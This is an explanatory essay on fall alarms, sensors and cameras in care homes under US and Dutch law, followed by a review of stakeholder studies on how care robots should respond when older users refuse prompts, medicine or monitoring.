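The best case for an alarm is a short trial with someone who has fallen before and whose habits the staff don't yet know. *Tag F689* (2022), an earlier text of the accident guidance, gives the example of a new resident with a history of falls. Staff use an alarm while they learn her routines and why she gets up, then remove it and deal with the cause, such as sitting too long in one position. Rader, Frank and Brady also saw possible value in temporary use after a stroke or hip replacement, when a person may forget to press the call button.

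This use is sensible even if alarms don't prevent falls on average, because its purpose is to gather information. But it should have an end date, because if the alarm is still there three months later and nobody has changed the care plan, it is no longer serving that purpose.

Thin staffing at night is a much weaker reason. An alarm can call a lone assistant to the right room, but with a long corridor to cover, she is the least able to get there in time. Pu and colleagues cite hospital observations in which 52% of activations were false alarms, and staff took an average of 65 seconds to respond if no nurse was already in the room. An unsteady person can stand up and fall in a few seconds. CMS permits alarms as part of a plan to prevent falls, but they should not be the main or only measure, and the home must have enough staff to answer them. A home that uses an alarm because it is short of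 staff will struggle to meet that staffing condition.

An alarm could still help after a fall. Without one, a resident who breaks her hip at night might lie on the floor until the next round. The draft memo lists a faster response to a fallen resident as one purpose of the devices, but the trials by Shorr and by Pu counted falls and injuries, not time spent on the floor. A faster response may be the strongest remaining argument for using alarms with residents who cannot call for help, though it supports alerting staff, not making noise at the bedside.

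Families often ask for alarms because they fear another fall. In the earliest trial, in 1993, patients, relatives and nurses accepted the alarms well, although the trial found no significant benefit for its 70 patients. Relatives deserve a proper answer to their fear, but they cannot authorise an alarm that restrains someone without treating a medical symptom. CMS forbids homes even to ask for permission to use such a restraint, and tells inspectors to consider whether it is for staff convenience when a home says the family requested it. If Mrs Adams's daughter asks for an alarm, staff could offer to take her mother to the toilet after every meal and show the daughter a record of these visits.

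*How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls in Hospital and Aged Care* (2026), a review, found that the main motive for using alarms was to avoid harm from falls, but that legal liability, cost and regulation also played a part. CMS added to the pressure on hospitals in 2008, when it stopped reimbursing them for the inpatient costs of falls. A nurse who removes an alarm may expect to be blamed for the next fall, but is unlikely to be blamed if a resident slowly stops walking.

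### Judging the effect on the resident

CMS holds homes responsible for knowing how their devices affect residents. If an alarm keeps a resident still and no medical symptom requires it, it is an improper restraint, even if the staff only wanted to protect her and regardless of what the manufacturer intended. The same alarm pad might restrain one resident but have no effect on her neighbour, who is deaf or ignores the noise and gets up.

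A maker therefore cannot promise that its alarm will never restrain anyone, but it can help a home notice when this happens. Most pads already detect movement, so the software could record how often a resident shifts or stands in the few days before the alarm's sound is turned on, and warn staff if she moves much less afterwards. Counting only alarms and falls would miss this harm, because a resident who is too frightened to stand may have neither.

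### Would a silent alert solve the problem?

An alternative is a pad that sends a message to a pager and makes no sound in the room. Under the restraint guidance, the alarms that may inhibit movement are those "audible to the resident(s)", so a silent alert avoids the most direct cause of fear. It also avoids waking a roommate.

A silent alert would be unlikely to prevent more falls than a loud one unless staff arrived sooner. Some of the pads in the Melbourne trial could already notify a nurse by pager, and silent alerts can also be false.

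A silent alarm can also restrict movement. If an assistant appears each time Mrs Adams leans forward and tells her to sit down, she may learn to stay put, as she did with the noise. The same alert helps her move if the assistant asks where she would like to go and offers an arm. CMS's general definition of restraint depends on whether a device restricts movement, regardless of how much noise it makes, so inspectors would have to watch what staff do when they arrive.

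A silent pad is also harder to refuse. A resident who hates a noisy alarm can complain about it or pull off the clip, but she may not know that a silent one is there. Staff would need to tell her about it, more than once if she forgets, and remove it if she objects and they have no authority to override her.

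## Sensors and cameras in residents' rooms under Dutch law

The Dutch Care and Coercion Act (*Wet zorg en dwang*), in force since January 2020, lists supervision among the kinds of care that staff may not simply impose on someone who resists. A resident's objection to a silent sensor in her bedroom therefore has legal effect. The Act covers people who need care because of dementia or an intellectual disability, in nursing homes and, with some extra safeguards, in their own homes.

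### What counts as involuntary care

*Wet zorg en dwang* (2021), an edition of the act by ActiZ and VGN, two Dutch associations of care providers, gives the text as amended that year. The act defines involuntary care as care that the client or the client's representative resists ("waartegen de cliënt of zijn vertegenwoordiger zich verzet") and that takes one of nine forms, such as giving medicine, restricting movement, locking someone in or searching the client's room. Another form is supervising the person ("uitoefenen van toezicht op betrokkene"). A bed pad that alerts staff when a resident gets up is plainly a way of supervising her, although the list does not name sensors or cameras.

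Parliament originally passed a broader definition. *Wet zorg en dwang psychogeriatrische en verstandelijk gehandicapte cliënten* (Staatsblad, 2018), the official publication of the act, also defined care as involuntary if the client or representative had not agreed to it. A sensor that nobody had discussed with the resident would therefore have been involuntary from the start. Under the amended text, it becomes involuntary only when somebody resists. The professional responsible for the resident's care plan must still try to get her agreement, or her representative's, and must record the reason if this fails, but a lack of agreement no longer starts the procedure for involuntary care.

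The government has drafted a larger revision of the act, *Voorstel van wet*, following an official evaluation of the act and its companion act on compulsory mental health care. The nurses' association V&VN commented on the draft bill in May 2025 in *Internetconsultatie Wet zorg en dwang* (2025). The revision does not seem to have taken effect yet. A draft decree that the government sent to parliament in October 2026, 1848.nl's *Ontwerpbesluit houdende wijziging van het Besluit zorg en dwang* (2026), still uses the act's old full name. The decree concerns sharing personal data to find someone a suitable place in an institution.

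### How an objection changes a sensor's legal status

Suppose Mrs Adams lives in a Dutch nursing home, where a nurse has put a pressure pad under her sheet. An expert has found that she cannot weigh her own interests in this decision, so her daughter acts as her representative and agrees to the pad. Because nobody resists, the pad counts as voluntary care. One night, Mrs Adams pulls it out and drops it on the floor. Under the act, a client's resistance at any moment cancels earlier consent, including a representative's consent, so using the pad is now involuntary care.

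A bed rail that she cannot lower falls under stricter rules, because it restricts her movement.

| | Pad that alerts staff | Bed rail she cannot lower |
|---|---|---|
| She can decide for herself and agrees | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| She cannot decide, and neither she nor her daughter resists | Voluntary | Staff must follow the main rules for involuntary care anyway |
| She resists, or her daughter does while acting for her | Involuntary | Involuntary |
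| If the professional responsible for her care plan is not a doctor, must a doctor agree to involuntary use? | No | Yes |

Dutch homes therefore have a legal reason, as well as a humane one, to replace rails with sensors. *Zorgtechnologie*, a January 2020 white paper by van Santen from an installer of care technology, presents sensors as a less intrusive alternative to physical restriction, which they usually are. But the lighter rules apply only while nobody resists, so a busy home avoids a good deal of work if it fails to notice a resident's resistance.

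If staff use every alert to steer Mrs Adams back to bed, the pad restricts her movement much as an audible alarm can. They should then follow the rules for the bed rail, even if she goes back without protest.

Under English law, the first step would be to decide whether Mrs Adams has the capacity to refuse the pad. The Dutch conditions for overriding her refusal depend on harm and do not include incapacity.

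### From the first objection to a decision

The night assistant who finds the pad on the floor can leave it there. If she puts it back, she is giving involuntary care that the care plan does not yet provide for. Only the professional responsible for the plan, here a nurse, can authorise that, and only in a situation that could not reasonably have been foreseen in the plan. By the fourth night that the resident pulls out the pad, the situation no longer meets that condition. When it is met, the nurse must also find that serious harm threatens and that no gentler measure would prevent it, record the decision in writing within 48 hours, and limit it to two weeks.

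The nurse must therefore begin what Dutch care workers call the step plan (*stappenplan*). She meets at least one professional from another discipline, say a physiotherapist, and offers Mrs Adams or her daughter the chance to attend. They have to discuss:

- what serious harm threatens, based on a list of the risks;
- what might be causing the behaviour;
- how the people and things around her contribute to it;
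- which voluntary options could prevent the harm.

In this invented case, Mrs Adams gets up at about two to use the toilet. She has fallen twice in two months and broken her wrist. The pad has a stiff edge and a cable, and an assistant remembers her calling it "that nasty thing".

The act defines serious harm broadly, as danger to life, serious physical injury, severe neglect, or serious psychological or financial damage, to the client or to somebody else. A considerable risk of any of these is enough. Another broken bone would qualify for Mrs Adams, but her daughter's worry would not. The harm must also result from behaviour caused by her dementia or a related mental disorder. If she forgets that she can no longer stand without help, her case probably fits. If she knows this and gets up because nobody answers the bell, her dementia is not the cause, and the home needs to respond when she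 rings.

The team then looks for something she will accept. Staff could offer her the toilet at half past one, lower the bed and light the way to the bathroom. They could also try a thinner pad without a cable, which would help show what she is refusing. If she refused the old pad because it was uncomfortable, she may not mind the new one. If she does not want staff told every time she gets up, she will object to any sensor she knows about. Replacing the pad with an infrared sensor behind the curtain would take away her way of showing resistance, which was to pull the pad out, and the notes might wrongly record that her resistance had ended.

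Suppose they try the toilet visits and the lower bed for three weeks, but Mrs Adams still gets up alone on several nights and falls again. She also pulls out the thin pad. The nurse may now consider involuntary care as a last resort. Besides showing the harm, the nurse must show that the sensor is necessary, suitable and proportionate to its purpose, and that no gentler option remains. She again consults someone from another discipline, and this time they must also weigh the harm the sensor could do, such as frightening Mrs Adams or ruining her sleep.

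They decide to use the pad between one and five in the morning for six weeks. The plan lists the staff who may use it and explains how they will phase it out by moving her toilet visit earlier until she no longer wakes needing to go. The nurse sends the plan to the home's *Wzd-functionaris*, a doctor, psychologist or specialist in special education who oversees involuntary care. The home may not tell this officer how to do the work, and if the officer finds that the plan does too little to avoid coercion, the nurse has to change it.

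Even then, staff do not have standing permission. Each time, the carer must establish that the harm described in the plan is present and that no gentler measure would be enough. If an assistant is sitting up with the neighbour and can hear Mrs Adams stir, the pad should stay off that night. A pad set to switch on automatically at one o'clock would come on without this check, so makers hoping to sell to Dutch homes would do better to require a carer's approval first.

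The act limits how long each stage can last.

| Stage | Who has to be involved | Longest term |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen situation | The professional responsible for the care plan | 2 weeks |
| First period in the care plan | An expert from another discipline | 3 months |
| Renewal | Also an expert who is not involved in her care | 3 months |
| Waiting for independent advice and changing the plan | An independent expert | One extension of up to 3 months |
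| After that advice | The team reviews the plan and informs the officer | 6 months at a time |

An unwanted sensor could therefore stay in use for nine months before the home has to work an independent expert's advice into the plan. An outsider joins the discussion after three months, but nine months is still a long time for a woman in her eighties with advanced dementia. Staff must also tell Mrs Adams and her daughter about the independent adviser who can support them, for instance if they want to complain.

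### Objecting to a device that nobody can see

A resident's objection is easy to recognise when a pad ends up on the floor, but harder when the sensor is in the ceiling. She might hang a cardigan over it, ask who is watching her, or stay out of her room until late in the evening, and tired staff can easily attribute this to dementia. The *Memorie van toelichting*, the government's explanation of its draft bill, acknowledges that the act's clients are often less able to express their wishes. According to Skipr's *IGJ ziet grote verschillen in toepassen gedwongen zorg*, the Dutch health inspectorate found in its review of 2022 and 2023 that some carers did not sufficiently realise when an action counted as coercion.

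*The experiences of people with dementia and intellectual disabilities with surveillance technologies in residential care* (Niemeijer et al., 2015) describes how residents lived with such devices, based on ethnographic fieldwork in a nursing home and a home for people with intellectual disabilities. The technology gave some residents new places to walk, and some of them got lost there. Others resisted it because they felt stigmatised, missed having company, or disliked being watched. A resident who misses company may well accept more supervision if it comes from a person in the room.

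In a white paper that draws on an earlier guide by Niemeijer and others, Van Santen observes that a woman who does not mind a carer seeing her undressed at bath time may still mind a camera. She knows the carer, but she cannot tell who is looking at the monitor or whether they mean her well. Van Santen adds that remote monitoring can protect privacy, because staff need to enter her room less often.

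*Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia*, a 2025 scoping review by van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and Wouters, mapped 31 articles from 14 countries and found that nursing staff tended to keep doing their usual rounds after the technology arrived. A resident could therefore have a sensor in her room and still have a nurse shine a torch on her at night. Staff had some reason to continue their rounds, since early faults such as false alarms and poor Wi-Fi had undermined their trust in the technology.

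The review identified 12 groups with a stake in surveillance, from nurses to software vendors. Residents featured in 20 of the articles, but in 17 of those somebody else supplied some or all of their views. Nursing staff rated safety above residents' experience of freedom, possibly because they feared blame for accidents. Nursing staff also have to decide whether a cardigan over a sensor is an objection. If they decide it is, they create paperwork for themselves and may lose an alert they rely on. A colleague from another ward, who has less at stake, could review the doubtful cases.

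ZorgKrant's *Meer registraties over gedwongen zorg in 2025*, a reprint of the inspectorate's statement of October 2026, gives the latest national figures. In nursing homes and district nursing, almost 2,700 registered clients experienced coercion or restriction in 2025, 8% more than in 2024. The inspectorate attributed the rise partly to better recording and clients with more complex needs, and partly to staff shortages, which leave residents with changing carers who know them less well. It analysed only providers that had supplied figures for three years, and the published total does not show how many cases involved supervision. The total looks low, given that more than 100,000 people live in Dutch nursing homes. Some homes surely use little coercion, but others probably do not recognise it when they use it.

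Researchers from Amsterdam UMC and the Trimbos Institute carried out the official evaluation of both acts in 2022 and looked separately at clients who do not resist. The Minister voor Langdurige Zorg en Sport (2023) described the report's conclusions as firm. Care organisations later made agreements to strengthen clients' rights. According to the text of these agreements on Sociaalweb, many places still apply the act poorly, professionals' knowledge lags behind, and many people receive too little information. Care workers complained that the law was too complicated and burdensome. Both complaints seem justified. The step plan protects Mrs Adams, but only after a carer has recognised her resistance and accepted the several meetings required to record it.

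Clients and relatives could report resistance themselves, but some do not know that the law exists. In *Nulmeting Ervaringen met de Wet Zorg en dwang* (2023), a survey by KansPlus, an association for people with intellectual disabilities, 75 of 334 respondents had never heard of it. The result may not apply to families of nursing home residents.

The draft bill's changes to the mental health act include a rule for people who have no representative and show neither agreement nor resistance. The provider would have to ask for a court-appointed mentor, and the absence of any sign of agreement would count as resistance. A similar rule for sensors would protect residents who cannot tell that they have one. It would also send many harmless motion sensors through the step plan, which overworked staff would resent.

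### Cameras and lamps that watch for falls

AI fall detection makes these problems more pressing because a resident cannot easily remove a ceiling camera. The software analyses images of the room and alerts staff when somebody appears to be on the floor. The Belgian company Nobi builds this into a ceiling lamp. The lamp can light the room when a resident sits up at night and, after a fall, ask her aloud whether she needs help.

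Some systems send staff a blurred image or a stick figure of the resident. This protects her dignity if she falls while undressing, but it is still supervision under the Dutch act, and she can still resist it. If the camera is built into a lamp, she would also need a way to refuse the camera and keep the light.

The published evidence on falls is limited. Bayen and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review*, followed a Californian dementia care home for three months. Its 43 cameras captured 16 falls, and the number dropped in the last month. Staff used the recordings to see how each person had fallen and what in the room had contributed, which is a sensible way to prevent further falls. But a one-month drop in a single home, without a comparison group, could easily be luck. Makers of lamps advertise much larger reductions from individual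 homes, but those figures have the same weakness.

The claim that cameras reduce emergency visits is more convincing, because it is easy to see how they would do so. When staff find Mrs Adams on the floor and nobody saw her fall, they may send her to hospital in case she hit her head. A recording can show that she slid down gently from the edge of the bed. *Real-Time Video Detection of Falls in Dementia Care Facility and Reduced Emergency Care* (Xiong et al., 2019) linked real-time detection to less use of emergency care. The founder of the company that sells the system co-wrote both American papers.

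Such results depend on what the researchers divided by, because cameras pick up minor falls that staff would otherwise have missed. If a home used to record ten falls and five hospital trips, and now records twenty falls and five hospital trips, the share of falls that end in hospital has halved, but residents are going to hospital just as often.

In the Californian pilot, cameras covered all the common areas but only the ten of the forty private bedrooms where residents and families had consented. It is unclear how many of the ten residents made the decision themselves.

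A home that installs a lamp with a camera in every bedroom may prefer to switch them all on and wait for objections. Van Santen argued against this because using video for every client is not a considered decision about any of them. The alternative is to start with every function off and have staff turn on the least intrusive one that a particular resident needs. But under the amended act, a lamp that nobody resists is voluntary care, even if the resident never agreed to it. If the home didn't tell her about the camera, it would fail in its duty to inform her and seek her agreement, but she would also be less likely to object.

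### When a relative signs for the camera

Several American states have laws on cameras in residents' rooms. They deal mainly with cameras that residents or relatives install themselves, often because they suspect neglect or theft, so these laws do not settle what a care home may do with its own system.

Minnesota's law took effect in January 2020, the same month as the Dutch act. The resident must consent on a written form, and anyone who shares the room must also consent. A representative may sign for the resident only if a medical professional has determined that she currently cannot understand what the monitoring involves, and only if she has not objected. The representative must first ask her whether she wants the camera and explain what it is, who may see the recordings, and that she can decline. She can object in words or by visible signs, and the form must record her response.

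In Minnesota, Mrs Adams's daughter would have to ask her mother and get a form signed before switching on a camera in her mother's room. If Mrs Adams shook her head, her daughter could not consent for her. In the Netherlands, the daughter's consent would also have no effect once her mother resisted, but staff could still impose supervision through the step plan if the risk of serious harm was high enough. Minnesota's rule gives Mrs Adams a firmer veto over a family camera, but the Dutch act covers more kinds of device, including the pad in her bed, which Minnesota's camera law does not cover because it records neither pictures nor sound.

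## What residents, relatives and staff think a robot should do

Under Minnesota's law, a daughter must give up the camera if her mother shakes her head. Designers of care robots have few rules this definite about what a robot should do right after someone refuses, so researchers have asked older people, relatives and staff. Most of them were judging an imagined robot. Their answers show what they think is right, which may differ from what they would tolerate at home.

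### Marie, Frank, Nina and Louis

ACCOMPANY, a European Union research project, adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, as a home companion for older people who live alone. The robot is intended for people who can make their own decisions but are becoming frail and forgetful. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on the project's 21 focus groups, in which 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK discussed such a robot. The participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers, such as relatives and neighbours, and 38 paid carers, according to *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues).

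The groups discussed four invented people:

- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and needs to walk more. She ignores the robot's suggestions to come to the window, has it fetch her water, and tells her nurse that she is moving around more.
- Frank, 89, talks about fishing with one old friend. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online forum.
- Nina, 70, has been irritable since a stroke. Her robot withholds help until she says please.
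- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and does not want the robot to alert his daughters-in-law. He recently lay on the floor for several hours.

All three groups of participants tried to reconcile the two sides. Older people tended to look for a compromise, such as having Frank try the forum and dropping the idea if he disliked it. Informal carers relied on persuasion. Paid carers preferred to negotiate, such as by letting Marie decide when to walk so that she would not miss a television programme. If this failed, older people mostly thought the older person's wishes should prevail, and informal carers expected to give in. Paid carers accepted that they could not force anyone, but were less willing to make concessions.

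The groups were probably less distinct than this suggests. One participant proposed pretending to press the wrong button so that Frank would come across the forum by accident. Draper and Sorell attribute this idea to an informal carer, but according to both the quotation's label and the earlier paper, the speaker was in a French group of older people. Several of the older participants had also been carers themselves.

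Opinions on Nina's case differed by country. Older Dutch participants put more value on politeness, even to a machine, and were more willing to let the robot insist on it. Many participants elsewhere thought Nina should decide for herself how polite to be, and one British participant called the idea of a robot insisting on manners infantilising.

### The argument for putting autonomy first

Before the focus groups met, Sorell and Draper had proposed six values for companion robots in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014): autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They define autonomy as the ability to set one's own goals and choose how to pursue them, and independence as the ability to carry out those choices without other people's permission or help. They argue that autonomy should normally take priority when the values conflict.

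Sorell and Draper see no reason to take away people's right to make their own mistakes at eighty unless they are cognitively impaired. Younger adults keep that right even if they are forgetful or unsteady. A middle-aged man, for example, may choose friends his family dislikes, even if he depends on his daughter for meals and laundry.

Sorell and Draper want a high threshold for interfering with an older person's choices, even for safety. They agree that a robot should not drop its user off a balcony on request, but say most risks are far smaller. Someone may prefer risking a week of bruises to staying in a chair, and they would let that person switch off the robot's prompts to use a walking frame. They hold this view even though they accept that a fall that counts as minor at 45 may be serious at 90.

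They say the robot should refuse in the balcony exception partly because it normally could not tell whether the person was competent to make the request. But it also could not tell whether someone refusing heart tablets was competent, so this reason could justify more caution than they want. Their best answer is probably to presume that an adult can decide, as English law does, and to let the robot interfere only when serious harm threatens. English law has no such serious-harm exception for adults with capacity, who may refuse even life-saving treatment.

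The focus groups had not seen this ranking, but they broadly agreed with it. They differed from it mainly over Louis. The predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should summon help after a fall, whatever he wanted. They would give him time to get up first, and a Dutch paid carer suggested waiting until he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. They would also let him choose whom the robot alerted and adjust the delay within narrow limits, but not turn the alert off.

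Sorell and Draper had already accepted that a robot might sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. The participants wanted it to do so every time. That seems reasonable for a man who cannot get up, but the groups never agreed on how long the robot should wait before sending the alert, and a very short delay would call the family out every week. Draper and Sorell suspected that some of the concern reflected paternalistic attitudes to older people.

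### May a robot coach disobey?

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, looked more closely at what the same groups, in which they count 122 participants, said about Marie. They treated her robot as a "re-enablement coach", which encourages people to keep doing what they still can. The question is whether the robot may refuse to fetch water when Marie asks for it, unless she walks to the kitchen too.

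| Group | May the robot disobey? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | Mostly no | Adults may make decisions that others think are bad for them |
| Informal carers | Mostly no, though they gave less weight to the wishes of people with cognitive impairment | Marie might be unable to get up, and going without water is dangerous |
| Paid carers | Generally no, but some would make exceptions, usually for safety | Force breeds resentment, though a robot that does everything may cost her the abilities she has |

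These answers are more alike than the reasons behind them. The informal carers objected mainly because Marie could become dehydrated, so leaving a jug of water beside her chair would remove most of their objection. Some of the older people worried about dehydration too, but they would still object, mainly because the machine would be overruling a grown woman who had asked for a drink.

Bedaf and colleagues conclude that people would probably resolve the conflict in favour of autonomy, but this worries them because a robot that fetches everything may weaken Marie until she needs more help than it can give. Paid carers had seen clients stop making an effort once somebody was there to do things for them. The older people's groups did not raise this loss of independence, although it would affect them most. But one older participant, who had spent four months in a chair, wanted the robot to be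 more forthright, saying that getting up hurts and you need somebody to prompt you.

The older participants were also less consistent than their answers suggest. Many thought Marie must have agreed to have the robot and so ought to cooperate with it. One Dutch participant said, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house." Some informal carers would take the robot away from a user who ignored it and give it to somebody else.

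Draper and colleagues argue that this is compatible with autonomy if the goals were reasonable and the user understood them beforehand. They compare it to accepting a car on condition that you give the neighbours lifts. The comparison works for someone who can easily manage without the car. In Hertfordshire, an older participant thought Marie should pay the robot some attention because nobody had made her choose between accepting it and going into care. An informal carer there proposed that users sign an agreement to have the robot instead of moving into a care home. A paid carer would have told Louis to accept the fall alert or lose the support that kept him at home. An agreement made on such terms is poor evidence that the person wanted the robot, or that a later refusal is unreasonable.

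Even if Marie freely agrees to have a robot, she should still be able to refuse any particular walk, such as one to the window, months later. Draper and colleagues accept that nobody should compel her to cooperate, but if the robot were taken away, she would also lose its help with fetching things. They suggest dividing the work between simpler machines, so that she could refuse the one that encourages her to walk and keep the one that fetches things.

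### A robot that takes residents to therapy

In a nursing home, a robot may have to keep to a timetable. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot in a Swiss home that would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments, walk with them to the therapy room and hand them over to the therapist. They spoke to 5 residents, 8 caregivers, 5 therapists, 3 relatives and 2 bystanders. In the interviews, people talked about each of the robot's tasks, then chose the three most important values for it from 14 cards. The researchers also held two focus groups and showed the residents in one what a real robot could do.

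Everyone accepted that a resident could refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting the refusal. "It should motivate but not decide," said one relative. Caregivers, therapists and relatives saw motivating residents as part of good care, since therapy is meant to help them. Two of the relatives also wanted the robot to be polite but show some authority, because they thought residents might not follow it otherwise.

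The residents' silence about a persuasive robot is weak evidence of their views. Only five took part, and a member of the care staff sat in on their focus group, which may have discouraged complaints. They may have disliked the idea or not thought of it. They did want a say in which of the robot's services they used, and one did not want to deal with the robot every day.

One therapist said that staff always try to motivate residents at least twice. After that, whether two more sentences are worthwhile depends on the person, and sometimes there is no chance of persuading them. The therapist thought it would be sensational if a robot could tell the difference, but doubted that it would pick up the nuances. A designer could easily make a robot try twice but leave out the judgement about whether to continue, which is much harder to program.

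Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy without the robot. One did not want to tell it where to go, and another did not want to burden it. They had already accepted the therapy and were refusing only the robot. A caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger, and that staff might not be able to find them afterwards. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision, and then tell staff so that they can step in if necessary. This might work well for someone who is a little unsteady, but if a resident can't find her room, staff would have to decide beforehand whether she can safely walk alone. She could be on the stairs by the time they read the message.

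### Mr A's bathroom and Mr K's tablets

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) put two harder cases to 22 caregivers and 25 nurses and other medical staff in South Korea, in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*. In one, Mr A has nearly fallen twice, so he leaves the bathroom door open for the robot to watch him, but he does not want it to watch while he undresses. In the other, Mr K gets very sleepy after his lunchtime medicine and does not want to take it today, but the robot hovers around him and keeps telling him to take it.

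The participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and a higher score means more agreement.

| Statement | Caregivers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| The robot should stop filming at once if the older person asks | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| It should stop prompting at the first refusal of medicine | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| It should stop if he still refuses or does not respond after about three instructions | 4.82 | 4.80 |
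| It should require him to take the medicine until he completes the prescribed dose | 4.77 | 4.32 |

The two groups differed clearly over the camera. The medical staff leaned towards obeying Mr A at once, while the caregivers leaned slightly against it. Kim and colleagues think caregivers see observation as part of their job, like giving medicine or keeping records. The caregivers also disagreed among themselves. The paper reports spread as standard deviations, but several of the values are impossibly large for a seven-point scale and match the reported test results only if they are variances. If so, the caregivers' standard deviation on the camera question was about 2.3 points, and some of them probably wanted the robot to stop immediately.

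Both groups opposed giving up on the medicine at the first refusal. They leaned towards stopping after about three attempts, but also slightly towards continuing until Mr K had taken the full dose, and a robot could not do both. The preference for three attempts may partly reflect the question, which mentioned that number. Many participants said that the robot should offer the medicine at least three times, but Kim and colleagues then designed their own robot to stop after three.

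No older people took part in Kim and colleagues' study. The researchers assumed that an older person's goals would be the same as the family's, and left out shared decision-making. That assumption removes much of the conflict they were trying to study, since Mr K's family may well want him to take the tablets he wants to skip. The scores measure how staff would treat his refusal, not whether someone in his position would find three prompts helpful or insulting.

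Kim and colleagues proposed to solve Mr A's problem by having the robot track the positions of his joints without storing pictures. This would prevent anyone from seeing him naked in a recording, but the robot would still watch him undress, which he had asked it not to do.

### When encouragement becomes pressure

Nobody in these studies seems to have objected to a single friendly reminder. Draper and Sorell's participants began to worry when the robot kept reminding people. One French informal carer pointed out that it could work ten hours a day without minding, and some participants saw this as an advantage. Others feared that it would wear people down until they complied, which Draper and Sorell count as coercion. A robot can keep asking unless a designer sets a limit, whereas a care assistant stops partly because she is tired or has somebody else to see to.

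Anyone setting a limit on prompts also has to decide whether it applies to each suggestion or to the whole day. If Marie's robot suggests a walk four times a day and stops after three prompts each time, she could hear twelve prompts a day without the robot breaking its rule. If she has said she is not walking today because her leg hurts, the limit should cover the whole day. ElliQ's published documents leave the same question open for stretching exercises.

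The content of the prompt matters at least as much. Draper and Sorell criticise a style of coaxing they call "let's do it together", in which the robot offers to join the person in a task they don't want to do. If a woman won't walk in the park because she is afraid of tripping, offering her an arm addresses her reason, but if she dislikes walking in the rain, offering to get wet with her does not. They argue that persuasion between adults means finding out why someone disagrees and taking the reason seriously.

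Mr K's robot would fail that standard the first time it repeated itself. He refuses the medicine because it makes him sleepy, and telling him again that it is time to take it doesn't address that. The second time, the robot could usefully ask whether he wants a nurse to find out about a different drug or a later dose. The Swiss therapist's two more sentences could be fine if they responded to something the resident had said.

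Encouragement also becomes pressure when a person who refuses loses something unrelated, as when the robot won't bring Marie water because she turned down a walk. The robot can explain that walking helps ulcers heal without taking anything away from her if she still refuses. Some participants imagined the robot turning off Marie's television or standing in front of it until she put her leg up, and they disapproved.

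The ACCOMPANY scenarios left out people with dementia, who may not remember the last prompt or be able to explain a refusal. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reports interviews with 14 relatives, care workers and other practitioners about a robot for people who lose track of time or place. Twelve were generally open to the idea if the robot supported people without correcting them. Several said that correction could upset a confused person, and that they sometimes chose to say nothing. One care worker thought people might take a correction better from a computer, because carers' constant corrections irritate them. The ACCOMPANY groups, by contrast, had doubted that a robot could persuade anyone as well as a human.

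Another care worker suggested that the robot could tell someone who woke at night that it was dark outside and not yet time to get up. A mental health practitioner hoped it could get a person back to bed without disturbing the carer. This could spare an exhausted daughter several broken nights. But if Mrs Adams gets up at two because she needs the toilet, a gentle voice sending her back to bed is as unhelpful as the alarm that led her to sit still. Ten of the 14 interviewees wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in some situations, such as when it detected danger or was uncertain. Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed nobody with dementia, so we don't know how such a voice would sound to someone who has it.

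### Who hears about a refusal

The Swiss therapists wanted the robot to notify them if a resident refused therapy. The Korean participants wanted it to keep a record when someone finally refused medicine, and to notify medical staff or a guardian. Both requests are reasonable, because a therapist should not have to wait for someone who isn't coming, and a doctor who learns that Mr K skips his lunchtime tablets because they make him sleepy may be able to change them.

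But reporting a refusal can also reopen the decision. Zhong and Schmiedel describe the notification as a way for staff to intervene when necessary. If the robot asks twice and reports the refusal, and a therapist then comes and asks twice more, the resident has to say no four times. She may go along with therapy just to avoid the therapist's visit. The decision stays hers only if staff sometimes read the message and leave her alone.

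Marie's case is more awkward because she tells her nurse something untrue. A Dutch paid carer liked the idea that patients could no longer cheat if a robot sent their measurements to the doctor. Draper and Sorell disagree. They point out that patients without robots can exaggerate how much they walk, and see no reason why Marie should lose that freedom by accepting one. They would let professionals check her account against the robot's records only with her consent. A British paid carer proposed that the nurse and patient look at the printout together, which would at least let Marie say that her leg hurt on the days she didn't walk.

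Draper and Sorell think a robot might justifiably raise an alarm without the person's consent if missed medicine became dangerous, much as it would after a fall. If the person lacks capacity, staff need to know about her refusals so they can work out what is in her best interests.

The older people in ACCOMPANY were fairly relaxed about health professionals seeing the robot's data, and some thought it no different from what a home carer would report. They were more wary of relatives seeing it. One older participant in Hertfordshire thought Louis's daughters-in-law should be told about falls he couldn't get up from, but not about his blood pressure readings. Kim and colleagues' design, which also sends the record of refused medicine to the family, would go further than many of these participants wanted.

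Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that a robot ask a resident's permission before it tells caregivers that she is unwell. They do not recommend the same when she refuses therapy, even though her reason, such as hip pain, can also be health information. It would be sensible for the robot to tell the therapist only that the resident is not coming. It could then tell the resident that it has done so, so that she knows who might come to the door and why, and ask her whether it may pass on her reason.

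### What people say about a robot they have not lived with

These studies can show which arguments people find persuasive, but not reliably how many people hold each view. ACCOMPANY recruited largely from its own user panels, and all the participants except the older people in Birmingham had already joined its earlier focus groups or user tests. People who dislike robots probably don't volunteer for these. Bedaf and colleagues' claim that their participants represent the general population is hard to accept, because 79% were women and the study excluded older people with cognitive decline. Draper and Sorell are more cautious and do not try to count or generalise the views they report. They also acknowledge that they wrote the scenarios to bring out values they had already chosen, so it is unsurprising that participants talked about those values.

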